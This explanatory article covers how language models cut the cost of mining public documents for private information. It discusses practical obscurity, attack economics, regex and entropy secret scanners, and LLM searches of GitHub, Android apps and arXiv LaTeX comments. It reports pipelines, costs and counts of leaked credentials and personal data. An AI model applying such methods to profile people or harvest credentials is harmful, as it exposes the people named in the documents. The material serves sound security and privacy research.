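# How large language models lower the cost of open-source intelligence and automated privacy harm from public documents

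## Why public information used to stay hidden

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the practice of collecting and combining information that anyone can lawfully obtain, to learn something about a person or an organisation. Its sources include newspapers, court files, company registers, social media posts, computer code and scientific papers. According to *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, American agencies have practised an early form of OSINT since the Foreign Broadcast Information Service was founded in 1941, largely to translate the foreign press. The official American definition, given in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's 2024–2026 strategy, *The INT of First Resort*, is "intelligence derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that meets a specific intelligence need. The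 definition therefore also covers data that must be bought.

Journalists, fraud investigators, stalkers and thieves can all use the same methods, which require neither a warrant nor a break-in. Yet most people whose names and words appear in public documents are never harmed by it, usually because nobody reads the documents, or nobody reads them to learn about that person. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read a passage and answer questions about it, can now do this reading at low cost. The effect depends on what protected people before, and the best-known account of that protection comes from a dispute over criminal records.

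### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection that public information has because finding it takes too much effort. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *practical obscurity* lists the usual barriers: having to travel to see the record, the passage of time and the limits of indexing. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) made the idea widely known. Schulz's *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* credits that decision with bringing the concept into the law on access to government records.

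The case concerned "rap sheets", the FBI's summaries of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI held them on more than 24 million people. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for the rap sheets of four members of one family under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. A state crime commission had described the family's company as dominated by organised crime. The FBI released three of the rap sheets after their subjects had died but refused to release the fourth. According to the Reporters Committee, the lawsuit began in 1979 and ended in the Supreme Court ten years later.

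The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the requesters' argument that people have almost no interest in hiding a summary of their arrests and convictions, because these are public events that courts record. The appeals court had largely agreed with the requesters, but the Supreme Court called their view a "cramped notion of personal privacy". The justices reasoned that if the summaries were freely available, nobody would need the FOIA to get them and the government would not have spent money compiling them. They saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find after a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". They also pointed out that 47 states restricted access to such summaries even where the individual events were public.

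In an earlier case, the Court had recognised a privacy interest in summaries of disciplinary cases at the Air Force Academy, even though the Academy had posted them on 40 squadron bulletin boards years before, mostly with the names removed. The Court reasoned that colleagues might never have identified a particular cadet or might have forgotten the affair.

The Court weighed this interest against the purpose of the FOIA, which is to show citizens what their government is doing. A private citizen's rap sheet shows very little about that, so the justices ruled that agencies may withhold such records as a category, without weighing each request. All nine agreed on the outcome, though two concurred only in the judgment.

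The ruling is famous but narrow. It interprets one statute, and the Court said expressly that it was not deciding when someone can sue for invasion of privacy or what the Constitution protects. It stopped the FBI from handing over a finished compilation, but a private person with enough time and money to travel could still visit the courthouses and make one, so the protection came from the expense of collecting the records.

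The protection that obscurity gave public records was weakening well before LLMs. *Information Flows in Online Court Records* (Hood and Nissenbaum, 2013) observes that until court records became electronic, obscurity normally limited how far they spread, how easily people could search them and how long the information lasted. As Ardia points out in *Privacy and Court Records*, American court files contain a lot of information that a stranger could misuse, from social security numbers to the names of sexual assault victims. Online access removed the trip to the courthouse, and search engines removed much of the difficulty of indexing, but someone still had to read the results and work out what they meant.

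Public facts stayed hidden because finding them took effort, and *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) gives a reason to mind when they come to light. On this theory, information always moves within a setting, such as a clinic, a workplace or a court, and each setting has norms about what people may appropriately reveal and who may pass it on to whom. A flow of information that breaks either kind of norm violates privacy, even if the information wasn't secret. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, a textbook section on research ethics, gives the example that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would mind the doctor selling the same records to a marketing company, because the recipient and the terms are different. A new use of information can therefore be unacceptable even if the information was already public. The theory gives no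 estimate of how often such violations will happen, which depends on how much effort they take.

### Three ways a public document can expose someone

The problems that people lump together as "leaks" differ in what makes them harmful, and they call for different kinds of search.

- **A secret.** The document contains a password, a card number or a key to a computer system. Whoever copies it can use it, whatever the rest of the document is about.
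- **A remark meant for few readers.** Two colleagues discuss in a draft whether a result really holds up, or what they think of a rival. Among the people for whom they wrote it the remark is ordinary, and in front of strangers it may end a friendship or a career.
- **A missing piece.** One post mentions a town, another a profession, a third a year of graduation. None of them gives much away, but together they may fit only one person.

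The rap sheet joins separate pieces of information, which is why the Court cared so much about compilation. Identifying someone can take very few pieces. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender together could single out 87% of the US population.

Before LLMs, the cheap way to search a large collection of documents was pattern matching, which finds text of a set form. Programmers usually describe the form with a regular expression (regex), a formula that can match, for example, everything shaped like an email address. This works for many secrets, such as card numbers and social security numbers, because they have a fixed shape. It is little use for finding a sensitive remark between colleagues. Such a remark is a context-dependent disclosure: it is sensitive because of its meaning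 in context, so it has no set format to search for.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, draw a similar distinction between "syntactic" secrets, which are short strings such as passwords, and "semantic" ones, which a reader can recognise only from contextual cues, sometimes spread over several documents. Some items in the list above can be either kind. For example, no regular expression for door codes will find a note saying that the code is "the year we moved in, backwards".

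### When a search pays

Suppose someone wants to profit from what public documents reveal about a particular target. The attempt is worth making when

p × v > c

where p is the chance of success, v is the value of a success to the searcher, and c is the cost of searching and checking. The left side is what the searcher can expect to gain on average, failures included.

This simplifies a condition that Herley (2016) applies to online crime in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. The average gain from an attack must exceed its cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Herley wanted to explain why most internet users escape regular harm even though they ignore most security advice. If any weakness were enough to attract an attacker, everyone would suffer attacks every day.

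Herley's explanation is based on how an attack's cost grows with the number of victims. Sending spam to twice as many people costs hardly any more: C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. Attacks of this type reach everyone. An attack that requires knowledge of the victim has a cost proportional to N, because somebody has to study each person. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, notes that knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

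An attacker who studied people one by one therefore had to choose rich or famous targets. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* reports that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth. Everyone else was safe from this sort of attention. Carlini and colleagues describe the same limit as a choice between putting great effort into one valuable target and running a generic attack against millions. Criminals could almost never do both.

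An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a fall in c. A fraudster considers searching everything public about an executive and about an ordinary person. Each search takes a human researcher several hours and costs $200. Then a machine does the same work for $2 per search.

| Target | p | v | p × v | Result when c = $200 | Result when c = $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 5% | $50,000 | $2,500 | gain of $2,300 | gain of $2,498 |
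| Ordinary person | 1% | $500 | $5 | loss of $195 | gain of $3 |

Almost nothing changes for the executive, since the search was worth making at the old price. The ordinary person goes from an unprofitable target to a slightly profitable one. Searching a million ordinary people would have lost $195 million before and would now earn $3 million, even though nothing about them or what they posted has changed. The cost is still proportional to the number of people, as in Herley's second type of attack, but it is now so small per person that the difference from spam matters much less.

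In this example, c must fall below $5, a fortyfold reduction. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that AI agents (LLMs that use tools such as web search and decide their own next steps) matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. Applied to the invented figures, that would reduce c to about $11, and the ordinary person would still not be worth the trouble. But the price of machine reading can realistically fall a hundredfold. Carlini and colleagues note that a small model, GPT-4o mini, was already more precise than the original GPT-4 had been at launch, at a hundredth of the price.

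Even when documents take little effort to read, attackers still have difficulty turning what they learn into money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, and Herley reports that stolen credentials sell for a tiny fraction of their face value. In the condition above, that difficulty keeps p and v low however far c falls. But Herley's argument is about people who want money. A stalker or a vengeful former partner may put a very high v on one particular ordinary person, and practical obscurity was always weaker protection against someone like that.

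### Tokens, precision and recall

To estimate c and p for a real search, one needs to know what reading costs and how often the reader is right.

LLM providers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. A hypothetical archive has 1,000 documents of 1,500 words each, and 20 of them contain a password. Each document is about 2,000 tokens long, so the archive is about 2 million. At a hypothetical price of $0.25 per million tokens, having a model read the whole archive to look for the passwords would cost 50 cents.

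Suppose 20 out of 1,000 documents contain a password, and a model flags 16 documents, 12 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, here 12 out of 16, or 75%. Recall is the share of all the relevant items that the model flagged, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. It is easy to do well on one measure by doing badly on the other. A model that flagged all 1,000 documents would have perfect recall but a precision of 2%.

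Poor recall lowers p because the searcher misses information that exists. Poor precision raises c because someone has to check the false alarms. Researchers disagree about how much false alarms matter. Carlini and colleagues think an attacker can mostly tolerate a model's mistakes, since if 10% of attempts fail because of hallucinations, the attacker loses 10% of the value. Herley thinks false alarms matter more because they can eliminate the profit when viable targets are rare. If one person in 10,000 is a viable target and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find a sign that is about 500 times more common among viable targets than among everyone else.

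The two views are compatible if we count the cost of false alarms. In the earlier example, searching for an ordinary person has an expected value of $5 and costs $2 by machine. Suppose one person in 100 has something the fraudster can use, and a human must check every alarm at a hypothetical $50 each. If the model raises two alarms per 100 people, checking adds $1 per person searched, and the fraud is still profitable. If it raises 20, checking adds $10 and the fraud loses money, even though the machine search still costs $2.

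Carlini and colleagues searched about half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, for passwords. Conventional leak-detection tools found slightly more than 300 at a precision just below 70%, while an LLM found more than 600 at a precision above 95%. The LLM cost roughly $60 to $100 for the whole collection, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tools. They estimated that the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that weeding out false alarms by hand costs nothing.

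## Searching code repositories for passwords by pattern

Pattern matching works best on published code, because most secrets in code have a fixed shape. Programmers share their work in repositories, which are project folders that keep every earlier version of each file. GitHub is the most popular site for hosting them. A program that relies on someone else's service, such as a map or a card payment system, usually has to identify itself with an API key, a long random string that works as a password for software. Programmers often write the key straight into the code. If they publish that code, anyone can copy the key and use the service in the programmer's name and at the programmer's expense.

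### How a secret scanner works

A scanner starts with regular expressions. Suppose a company issues keys that all begin with "zq_", followed by 16 capital letters or digits. The expression `zq_[0-9A-Z]{16}` matches every such key. The square brackets list the permitted characters, and the braces give their number. Hardly any other text will match. Many real companies use similar prefixes. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, point out that a fixed prefix doesn't make a key easier to guess, but it makes a leaked key much easier to find.

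For secrets without a brand, scanners use looser rules, such as "any string that follows the word *key*, *token* or *password*". These match a lot of rubbish, including the placeholders that programmers put in examples, so most scanners then discard strings that do not look random. The usual test is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the different characters in the string, and p is the share of the string that each one makes up. Take the password "summer22". It has eight characters, of which "m" and "2" each appear twice (p = 1/4) and "s", "u", "e" and "r" each appear once (p = 1/8). Each of the repeated characters contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 and each of the others 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, so

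H = 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.375 = 2.5 bits per character.

A string's entropy is highest when all its characters differ, and it then equals log₂ of the string's length. For eight characters that is 3, so a scanner that keeps only strings scoring above 3 discards every password of eight or fewer characters, even a random one. Gitleaks, a popular free scanner, uses a cutoff of 3.5 for generic secrets, according to *Rare Not Random*, an essay by the scanner's author. A string needs at least 12 different characters to reach 3.5, and many passwords that people choose for themselves have fewer.

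The formula also ignores character order, so "summer22" scores the same as any scramble of its characters. A long phrase in plain English can score as high as a real key. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which scores about 4.1, practically the same as a random 47-character string.

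Gitleaks' author has since replaced entropy in a successor tool. Help Net Security's *Betterleaks* explains that the new filter measures how well a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens for an LLM, compresses a string. Ordinary language compresses well, unlike random characters. Aikido, a security company that uses the new tool in its own product, reports recall of 98.6%, compared with 70.4% for entropy. The essay gives the same recall for the new filter, with a precision of 57.3%. The test covered only strings that a scanner had already picked out, so it measured the filter and not the whole search. A password made of a common word and two digits, such as "summer22", should also compress well, so the change probably does little to help find it.

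The last step is confirmation, and the surest method is to try the key. GitHub's *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot* describes a check that sends a leaked credential to an unobtrusive part of the service it belongs to and sees whether it still works. The scanner must know which service that is, and a password alone rarely indicates it. Academic researchers generally don't try the keys they find, because even one use could cost the owner money or expose private data. Instead, they have people read the surrounding code.

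*WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of code that chatbots wrote for users, shows how many pattern matches the later steps can remove. Regular expressions picked out 1,380 conversations that seemed to contain an API key or similar secret, but many of the strings were placeholders the chatbot had left for the user to fill in. A small machine learning model reduced the total to 209 conversations, and a manual check found real secrets in 111 of them.

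### What scanners have found on GitHub

Meli and colleagues did the first large study of secrets on GitHub. They chose 15 kinds of API key and four kinds of private cryptographic key, all with distinctive formats, and wrote a regular expression for each. They left out passwords because a password can be almost any string. From October 2017 to April 2018 they used GitHub's search every half hour to find new files likely to contain keys, and also searched a snapshot of 3.4 million repositories containing 2.3 billion files.

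Three filters then checked every match. One rejected strings whose entropy was far from the average for that kind of key. Another rejected strings containing a common English word of five letters or more, and the last rejected runs such as "AAAA" or "ABCD". This left 201,642 different secrets in more than 100,000 repositories. In the half-hourly searches, 99.29% of the strings that the regular expressions matched passed all three filters.

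That figure measures only agreement between the expressions and the filters, though it is often quoted as accuracy. The study also included a better test, using RSA keys, a common type of private key whose internal structure software can verify. Of the 25,437 RSA keys that the expressions matched in the searches, only 67 were malformed. The filters caught 17 of those and wrongly rejected about 450 good keys. So the precision came almost entirely from the keys' fixed format rather than from the filters.

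A genuine key can still be harmless, for example if it is used only for testing. Two reviewers examined each of 240 candidates in context, and a third settled disagreements. From their judgments, Meli and colleagues estimated that about 89% of the secrets were sensitive.

A new file typically appeared in GitHub's search results within 20 seconds, so a programmer who published a secret by mistake had almost no time to remove it before others could find it. A single ordinary account, working within GitHub's limits, could collect about 99% of the files that matched the queries. After 16 days, 81% of the secrets were still there. When owners removed a secret but kept the repository, they never erased the old version from its history, so anyone could still retrieve it.

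The numbers have grown a great deal since then. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits (saved batches of changes) on GitHub in 2025. That is 34% more than in 2024 and up from about 11 million in 2021. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, and a count like this can also rise because a company adds detection rules. Programmers are also publishing much more code. According to GitGuardian, public commits rose by nearly 43% in 2025, to 1.94 billion, so there were about 15 new secrets per thousand commits, slightly fewer than the year before.

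### Why scanners raise false alarms and miss real secrets

Meli and colleagues could choose which formats to search for, but a company protecting its own code has to look for every kind of secret, and scanners do much worse at that. Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public repositories in which people had labelled 97,479 candidate strings and found 15,084 to be real secrets. The table shows five of the nine, with recall defined as the share of distinct secrets that the tool reported anywhere in the right repository.

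| Tool | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's own scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | under 1% | 67% |

No tool did well on both measures. TruffleHog, another widely used free scanner, found about half of the secrets but raised about 16 false alarms for each real one. SpectralOps, a commercial product that uses machine learning, raised 1.5 million alerts, of which fewer than 5,000 matched a known secret.

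Basak and colleagues read 50 false alarms from each tool to find the causes, and the main one was loose regular expressions. One tool treated any name ending in "key" or "token" as a secret and so reported "testkey". Another expression, meant for passwords, matched "pwd", a command that prints the name of the current folder. Entropy filters let through GitHub's long commit identifiers, which look random but are public. TruffleHog reported part of a web address as a GitLab access token because it was the right length and near the word "gitlab".

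The researchers also read 50 missed secrets per tool. The expression that required "key" or "token" at the end of a name failed when the word came at the beginning. GitGuardian's tool, ggshield, skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most secrets. TruffleHog had no rule for some services. Because these gaps differ from tool to tool, running several scanners will find more secrets than running only the best one. Gitleaks, for example, reported only 18% of the real secrets that ggshield found.

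These scores depend heavily on the benchmark. It includes only candidates that matched at least one of 761 regular expressions, so tools aren't penalized for missing other secrets, which inflates every tool's measured recall. But when a tool reports a real secret that the benchmark lacks, it counts as a false alarm, which lowers the tool's measured precision. Only 150 of the benchmark's 15,084 real secrets, or 1%, are passwords.

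Gitleaks has a recall of only 24% on another benchmark, CredData, where passwords make up 30% of the credentials, according to figures in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025). The two tests also differ in other ways, but the drop from 88% is what one would expect of a tool that relies on fixed formats and an entropy cutoff.

### Adding a language model

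Researchers used neural networks to look for passwords before they tried LLMs. Biringa and Kul describe one such system, PassFinder, which monitored 539,012 GitHub repositories for 75 days and detected 142,479 passwords in 64,045 of them. However, it needed labelled examples for training and did not transfer well. When other researchers ran it on Android apps, it found no valid secrets.

An LLM can be added to a scanner with little change to the rest. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) kept the regular expressions that propose candidates and replaced the filter with an LLM. The model received each candidate with a 200-character window of the surrounding code and decided whether it was a real secret. They used SecretBench and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high.

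GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached an F1 of 0.84 without any examples and 0.94 with a few. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, did poorly at first, but its F1 rose to 0.985 after Rahman and colleagues trained it further on 24,000 labelled candidates. On a test set, the trained model missed 37 of 1,500 secrets and wrongly flagged four of 1,500 other strings. It took about 0.19 seconds per candidate on a single graphics card.

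There are reasons to expect less in practice. SecretBench contains only 4,457 distinct secrets, many of them repeated, and Rahman and colleagues kept 15,000 of the 15,084 labelled instances. Copies of the same secret could therefore end up in both the training and the test data, and a model that has seen the answer has an easier task. (GPT-4o had no such training, so its score doesn't have this problem.)

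Real secrets also make up less than half of candidates. With the same error rates, the trained model's precision would still be above 98% on SecretBench as a whole, where about 15% of candidates are real. But in a stream like SpectralOps' alerts, where about 0.3% are real, roughly half of the candidates the model kept would be false positives.

The study also repeats the old bias against counting weak passwords as secrets. In one example, a login function accepts the user name "user123" and the password "password". Rahman and colleagues count the model's "not sensitive" label as correct because the strings lack the complexity and randomness typical of actual secrets, even though an intruder would need only those two strings to log in.

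Alecci, Samhi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in detecting Secrets in Android Apps*, searched with a language model instead of regular expressions. Their system, SecretLoc, unpacks an app and gives GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, the file of text constants and a list of all the strings in the code. The model picks out possible secrets, then re-examines each one with the surrounding code and either names its type or rejects it. On 2,115 apps in which older tools had found secrets, SecretLoc found 93% of the known ones and flagged 3,671 more. Alecci and colleagues checked 94 of the extra finds by hand, and 76 were real.

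Not all the extra finds depended on the model's ability to read. Of the 3,671, 1,576 matched regular expressions that were already in use, so a plain pattern search of the same strings would have found them too. If 81% of the 3,671 are real, as in the sample, roughly 1,400 real secrets remain that matched none of those expressions. Some belonged to services that the older tools had no rules for, such as OpenAI. Others, such as database passwords, had no standard format. SecretLoc also found several Google keys that developers had re-encoded, which hid the familiar opening letters.

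Alecci and colleagues then ran SecretLoc on 5,000 apps newly downloaded from Google's app store. It flagged at least one secret in 2,124 of them, or 42.5%, and 79% of a checked sample were real. Some keys are safe to publish if the developer has set them up properly, so 42.5% is not the share of apps open to attack. *Leaky Apps* (Schmidt, Schrittwieser and Weippl, 2025) used a narrower measure. According to Guardsquare (2025), a vendor of app security software, the study unpacked 10,331 Android and iOS apps and found 416 valid credentials, about four per hundred apps.

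SecretLoc takes 43 seconds and costs $0.008 per app, or about $40 for all 5,000. A more thorough version, which showed the model the surrounding code for every string from the start, cost $0.79 per app and found only two more secrets in a sample of 96 apps. The choice of model mattered far more. The best open-weight model that Alecci and colleagues could run on their own graphics card found only 25% of the known secrets. Rahman and colleagues got excellent results from an even smaller model, but they had trained it for the task and asked it only to judge candidates, not find them. All of these models are now old, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to what an open-weight model could do today.

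Biringa and Kul also report an F1 of 0.985, with an average of 0.973 over five runs, but for a different task. They used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to turn each credential into a list of 768 numbers, then trained a small neural network to sort the lists into eight types, such as passwords and private keys. They compare the result with an F1 of 0.333 for Gitleaks and 0.017 for TruffleHog, but those tools had to find the credentials among 19 million lines of code, whereas the network only had to classify them. None of the eight types is "not a credential", so the score doesn't measure false alarms.

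### Where patterns remain the better tool

An LLM adds almost nothing to the search for keys with a distinctive format. A good regular expression is correct about 99% of the time, gives the same answer every time, and runs fast enough to search billions of files. Rahman and colleagues' model would need about 14 years on one graphics card to classify one candidate from each of the 2.3 billion files in Meli and colleagues' snapshot.

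Cost is a weaker objection. If each of 2025's 1.94 billion public commits were 2,000 tokens long and a model cost $0.25 per million tokens, the hypothetical price used earlier, reading them all would cost about $970,000. That is a lot for one researcher, but it is only around three cents for each secret GitGuardian counted, some of which give access to company databases.

It makes sense to use each method where it is strong, as GitHub does. Its product finds branded keys by pattern and uses an LLM for passwords because they are "notoriously difficult to detect with conventional programming approaches" (GitHub, *Finding leaked passwords with AI*). When GitHub made the password feature generally available in October 2024, more than 350,000 repositories had already switched it on (GitHub, *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available*, 2024). GitHub still put the resulting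 alerts in a separate tab marked "Experimental".

Using patterns to choose what the model reads, as Rahman and colleagues did, saves the most money, but a secret that the patterns miss never reaches the model. This drawback matters more as programmers write more of their instructions in ordinary language. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an AI agent to do a task. Some contain credentials in the middle of English sentences, where existing detectors do not search.

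## 100,000 arXiv submissions read by a language model

Credentials also turn up among ordinary sentences in scientific papers. arXiv is the largest website for preprints, which are papers shared before peer review, and it publishes most papers' source files beside the PDF. These are the text, images and other files from which a program builds the PDF, and they often contain notes that the authors wrote only for each other. In *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, Dubniczky, Borsos and Tihanyi (2025) had an LLM read such notes in a sample of 100,000 submissions, and it flagged almost 10,000 of them as containing something sensitive. According to USENIX's *WOOT '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the researchers presented a revised version in August 2026 at WOOT, a conference on attack techniques.

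### How private notes become public

Most mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists write their papers in LaTeX. The author types plain text mixed with formatting commands, and a program turns this into a PDF. The program ignores anything that follows a percent sign on a line, so an author can write:

`The effect is significant. % only if we leave out the second lab`

In this invented example, the PDF shows the sentence but not the ignored text, usually called a comment. Anyone who downloads the source file can read both.

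*Scienceography* (Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yan, 2012) found comments in 90.4% of the mathematics papers and 95.3% of the computer science papers in its arXiv sample. The average computer science paper had 772 words of comments, and the average mathematics paper had 395. Some comments were instructions from publishers' templates. Others were notes between co-authors or authors' reminders to themselves, and many were sentences or whole paragraphs that someone had cut. Authors can cut a paragraph by putting percent signs in front of it, which makes it easy to restore.

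Submissions contain unused files because authors tend to upload the whole project folder. Dubniczky and colleagues mention placeholders, old versions and formatting guides. The most revealing files come from collaborative platforms such as Overleaf, where several people can edit a LaTeX paper together. These can include measurements, discussions and working notes that nobody meant to publish.

arXiv has good reasons to want source files. Its help page *Why Submit the TeX/LaTeX Source?* explains that they keep structural information that a finished document loses, such as which equation a reference points to. arXiv can therefore convert papers to new formats, including web pages that work better for visually impaired readers. The same page considers what authors should do about "potentially embarrassing self-comments" and answers that they should probably take them out. An author who forgets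 can't easily repair the damage. As Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv*, the source files of old versions stay public after the author uploads a new one.

### From 12 million comments to 6.6 million

Dubniczky and colleagues call their method LaTeXpOsEd. It has four phases: downloading the papers, extracting the text, searching it, and checking and sorting the results.

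The researchers first tried to download the papers one by one, but arXiv's limits slowed them to about seven a minute, so the whole sample would have taken around 240 hours. Anyone can get source files faster by downloading them in bulk from Amazon's cloud storage, as arXiv's *Bulk Access Overview* describes. The researchers fetched 808 archives this way, each holding about 125 papers. The download came to 400 gigabytes, or 1.2 terabytes unpacked, and cost $37.

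About 8% of the submissions had no source files, which left roughly 92,000. The researchers extracted every LaTeX comment from these and worked out which files each finished paper used. They also checked the images for metadata, the hidden data that cameras and editing programs store in a picture, and deleted the images to save space. Nearly 1,200 images had metadata the researchers considered sensitive, and 631 of those included the coordinates where the photo was taken.

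The papers contained more than 12 million comments. Dubniczky and colleagues removed empty comments, decorative lines, pure formatting commands, boilerplate and duplicates. They also dropped any comment that occurred more than ten times in the collection, because these were mostly formatting remnants or single words. About 6.6 million comments remained. This left an LLM with fewer than 275 million tokens to read, about a ninth of the roughly 2.4 billion in the full LaTeX text.

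Some authors had already cleaned their files. About 4,600 papers had LaTeX code but no comments, as if someone had deliberately removed them. The research arms of large companies, including Google, Microsoft, Intel and Apple, were over-represented among these papers, which suggests that some employers routinely clean files. The papers' countries of origin were much the same as for arXiv as a whole.

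In the third phase the researchers searched the material in three ways:

- They ran regular expressions over the comments to find web addresses, email addresses, bank account numbers and similar strings. They also used TruffleHog and a public collection of 1,750 patterns. This amounted to more than 150 million searches and took 66 minutes on a laptop.
- They gave the comments to an LLM, which looked for context-dependent disclosures.
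- They traced every file that the finished paper used and kept the others. After they had discarded figures, bibliographies and similar files, about 70,000 remained, including data tables, program code, logs and backups.

The researchers searched the unused files only with pattern matching and metadata tools. They would probably have missed a text file of meeting minutes, although an LLM could have read it as easily as a comment.

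In the last phase, the researchers used a program to filter out obvious false alarms and checked some of the rest by hand. When they confirmed that a login was exposed, they tried to find the submission authors' contact details and warn them.

### Choosing a model

To choose an LLM, Dubniczky and colleagues built a benchmark called LLMSec-DB. It has 300 synthetic snippets, 200 with sensitive content and 100 without, which they embedded in text from 1,000 PDF files because models do worse on longer inputs. A model had to assign each snippet to one or more of six classes:

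- personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data that identify a person, alone or in combination, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers;
- credentials, such as passwords, keys and card details;
- network identifiers, such as user names and the addresses of machines;
- peer review, which covers reviewers' comments, replies to them, and the authors' private discussions of how to reply;
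- conflict, meaning disputes between co-authors but not with reviewers;
- other, which also covers snippets with nothing sensitive in them.

Dubniczky and colleagues scored 25 models in two ways. An exact match requires all the right classes and no wrong ones, while the looser measure requires only one right class. For example, a model that flags the user name in a snippet but misses the password next to it fails the exact measure and passes the looser one. They cared more about the looser measure because any correct flag would lead a person to look at the snippet and see the password too.

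| Model | Exact match | At least one class right | Credentials found (of 50) | Snippets wrongly flagged as PII | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7% | 91.7% | 50 | 16 | $1.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0% | 87.7% | 50 | 10 | $3.00 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 80.0% | 91.0% | 50 | 11 | $0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.0% | 86.3% | 49 | 7 | $0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 93.3% | 50 | 24 | $1.25 |
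| Ministral 3B | 49.3% | 56.7% | 37 | 11 | $0.04 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 got more of the 300 snippets exactly right than any other model. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B got eight fewer, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and cost about an eighteenth as much. Its weights are also open, so anyone can download it and run it without Alibaba's supervision. Dubniczky and colleagues chose Qwen for the full search.

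TruffleHog scored below 10% on both measures. The comparison is a little unfair, since TruffleHog was designed to find credentials, not disputes between co-authors. But it found only four of the 50 real credentials, while the better models found them all. If not flagging a harmless snippet counted as correct, a scanner that never flagged anything would have scored 33%, so TruffleHog must have lost many of those points through false alarms, which the researchers describe as exceptionally numerous.

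The benchmark is less informative about peer review and conflict, the classes for which an LLM matters most. Dubniczky and colleagues break down the errors for credentials, PII and network identifiers but not for these two, so a model could have done well overall while often confusing them.

### What the search found

Qwen flagged 9,926 papers, or 9.9% of the sample. Dubniczky and colleagues report 13,806 detections: 6,984 for PII, 3,386 for peer review, 3,283 for conflict, 106 for network identifiers and 47 for credentials. Each paper counts at most once per class, so a paper with 20 comments about its reviewers adds one detection under peer review, and a paper with both a password and a phone number adds one under credentials and one under PII.

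The credentials included logins for email and GitHub accounts, project websites and conference submission pages. In many cases the login page's address appeared next to the password, so a thief would have known where to use it.

Separately, pattern matching found about 42,500 different web addresses in the comments. Nearly 650 of these led to private files or folders on cloud services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and about 70% of the content opened without a password. Strangers could edit around 85% of the shared documents, probably because the authors had set them up for working together. The files included peer reviews, drafts of other papers, unpublished training data and spreadsheets whose measurements differed from those in the published article. Some contained survey data, in a few cases with participants' answers beside their email addresses.

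| Find | Method | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with PII in comments | LLM | 6,984 |
| Papers with peer-review material | LLM | 3,386 |
| Papers with disputes between co-authors | LLM | 3,283 |
| Papers with login credentials | LLM | 47 |
| Links to private cloud files | patterns | about 650 |
| Addresses of private code repositories | patterns | 658 |
| Bank account numbers | patterns | 92 |
| Social security numbers (US and UK) | patterns | 26 |
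| Amazon cloud access keys | patterns | 2 |
| Photos with coordinates | metadata check | 631 |

Some of the worst exposures could therefore be found without an LLM. A link to a shared folder has a fixed form, so a regular expression can find it. Someone then has to open the link and judge from context whether the contents were meant to be private. Dubniczky and colleagues did this sorting partly by hand and partly with LLMs. In their final summary, they count only 129 private documents and folders, compared with the 650 links, and do not explain the difference.

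The LLM was essential for identifying disputes and peer-review notes because no word list would reliably separate "I don't believe this result", written about the authors' own experiment, from the same sentence about someone else's theory.

Passwords fall in between. Several of the anonymised examples have the word "password" or "pass" right before the secret, so a loose pattern would have found them, but with many false alarms. In one paper about weak passwords, for instance, the conventional tools flagged the passwords it discussed as leaks. An LLM can tell from the surrounding text that they are only examples.

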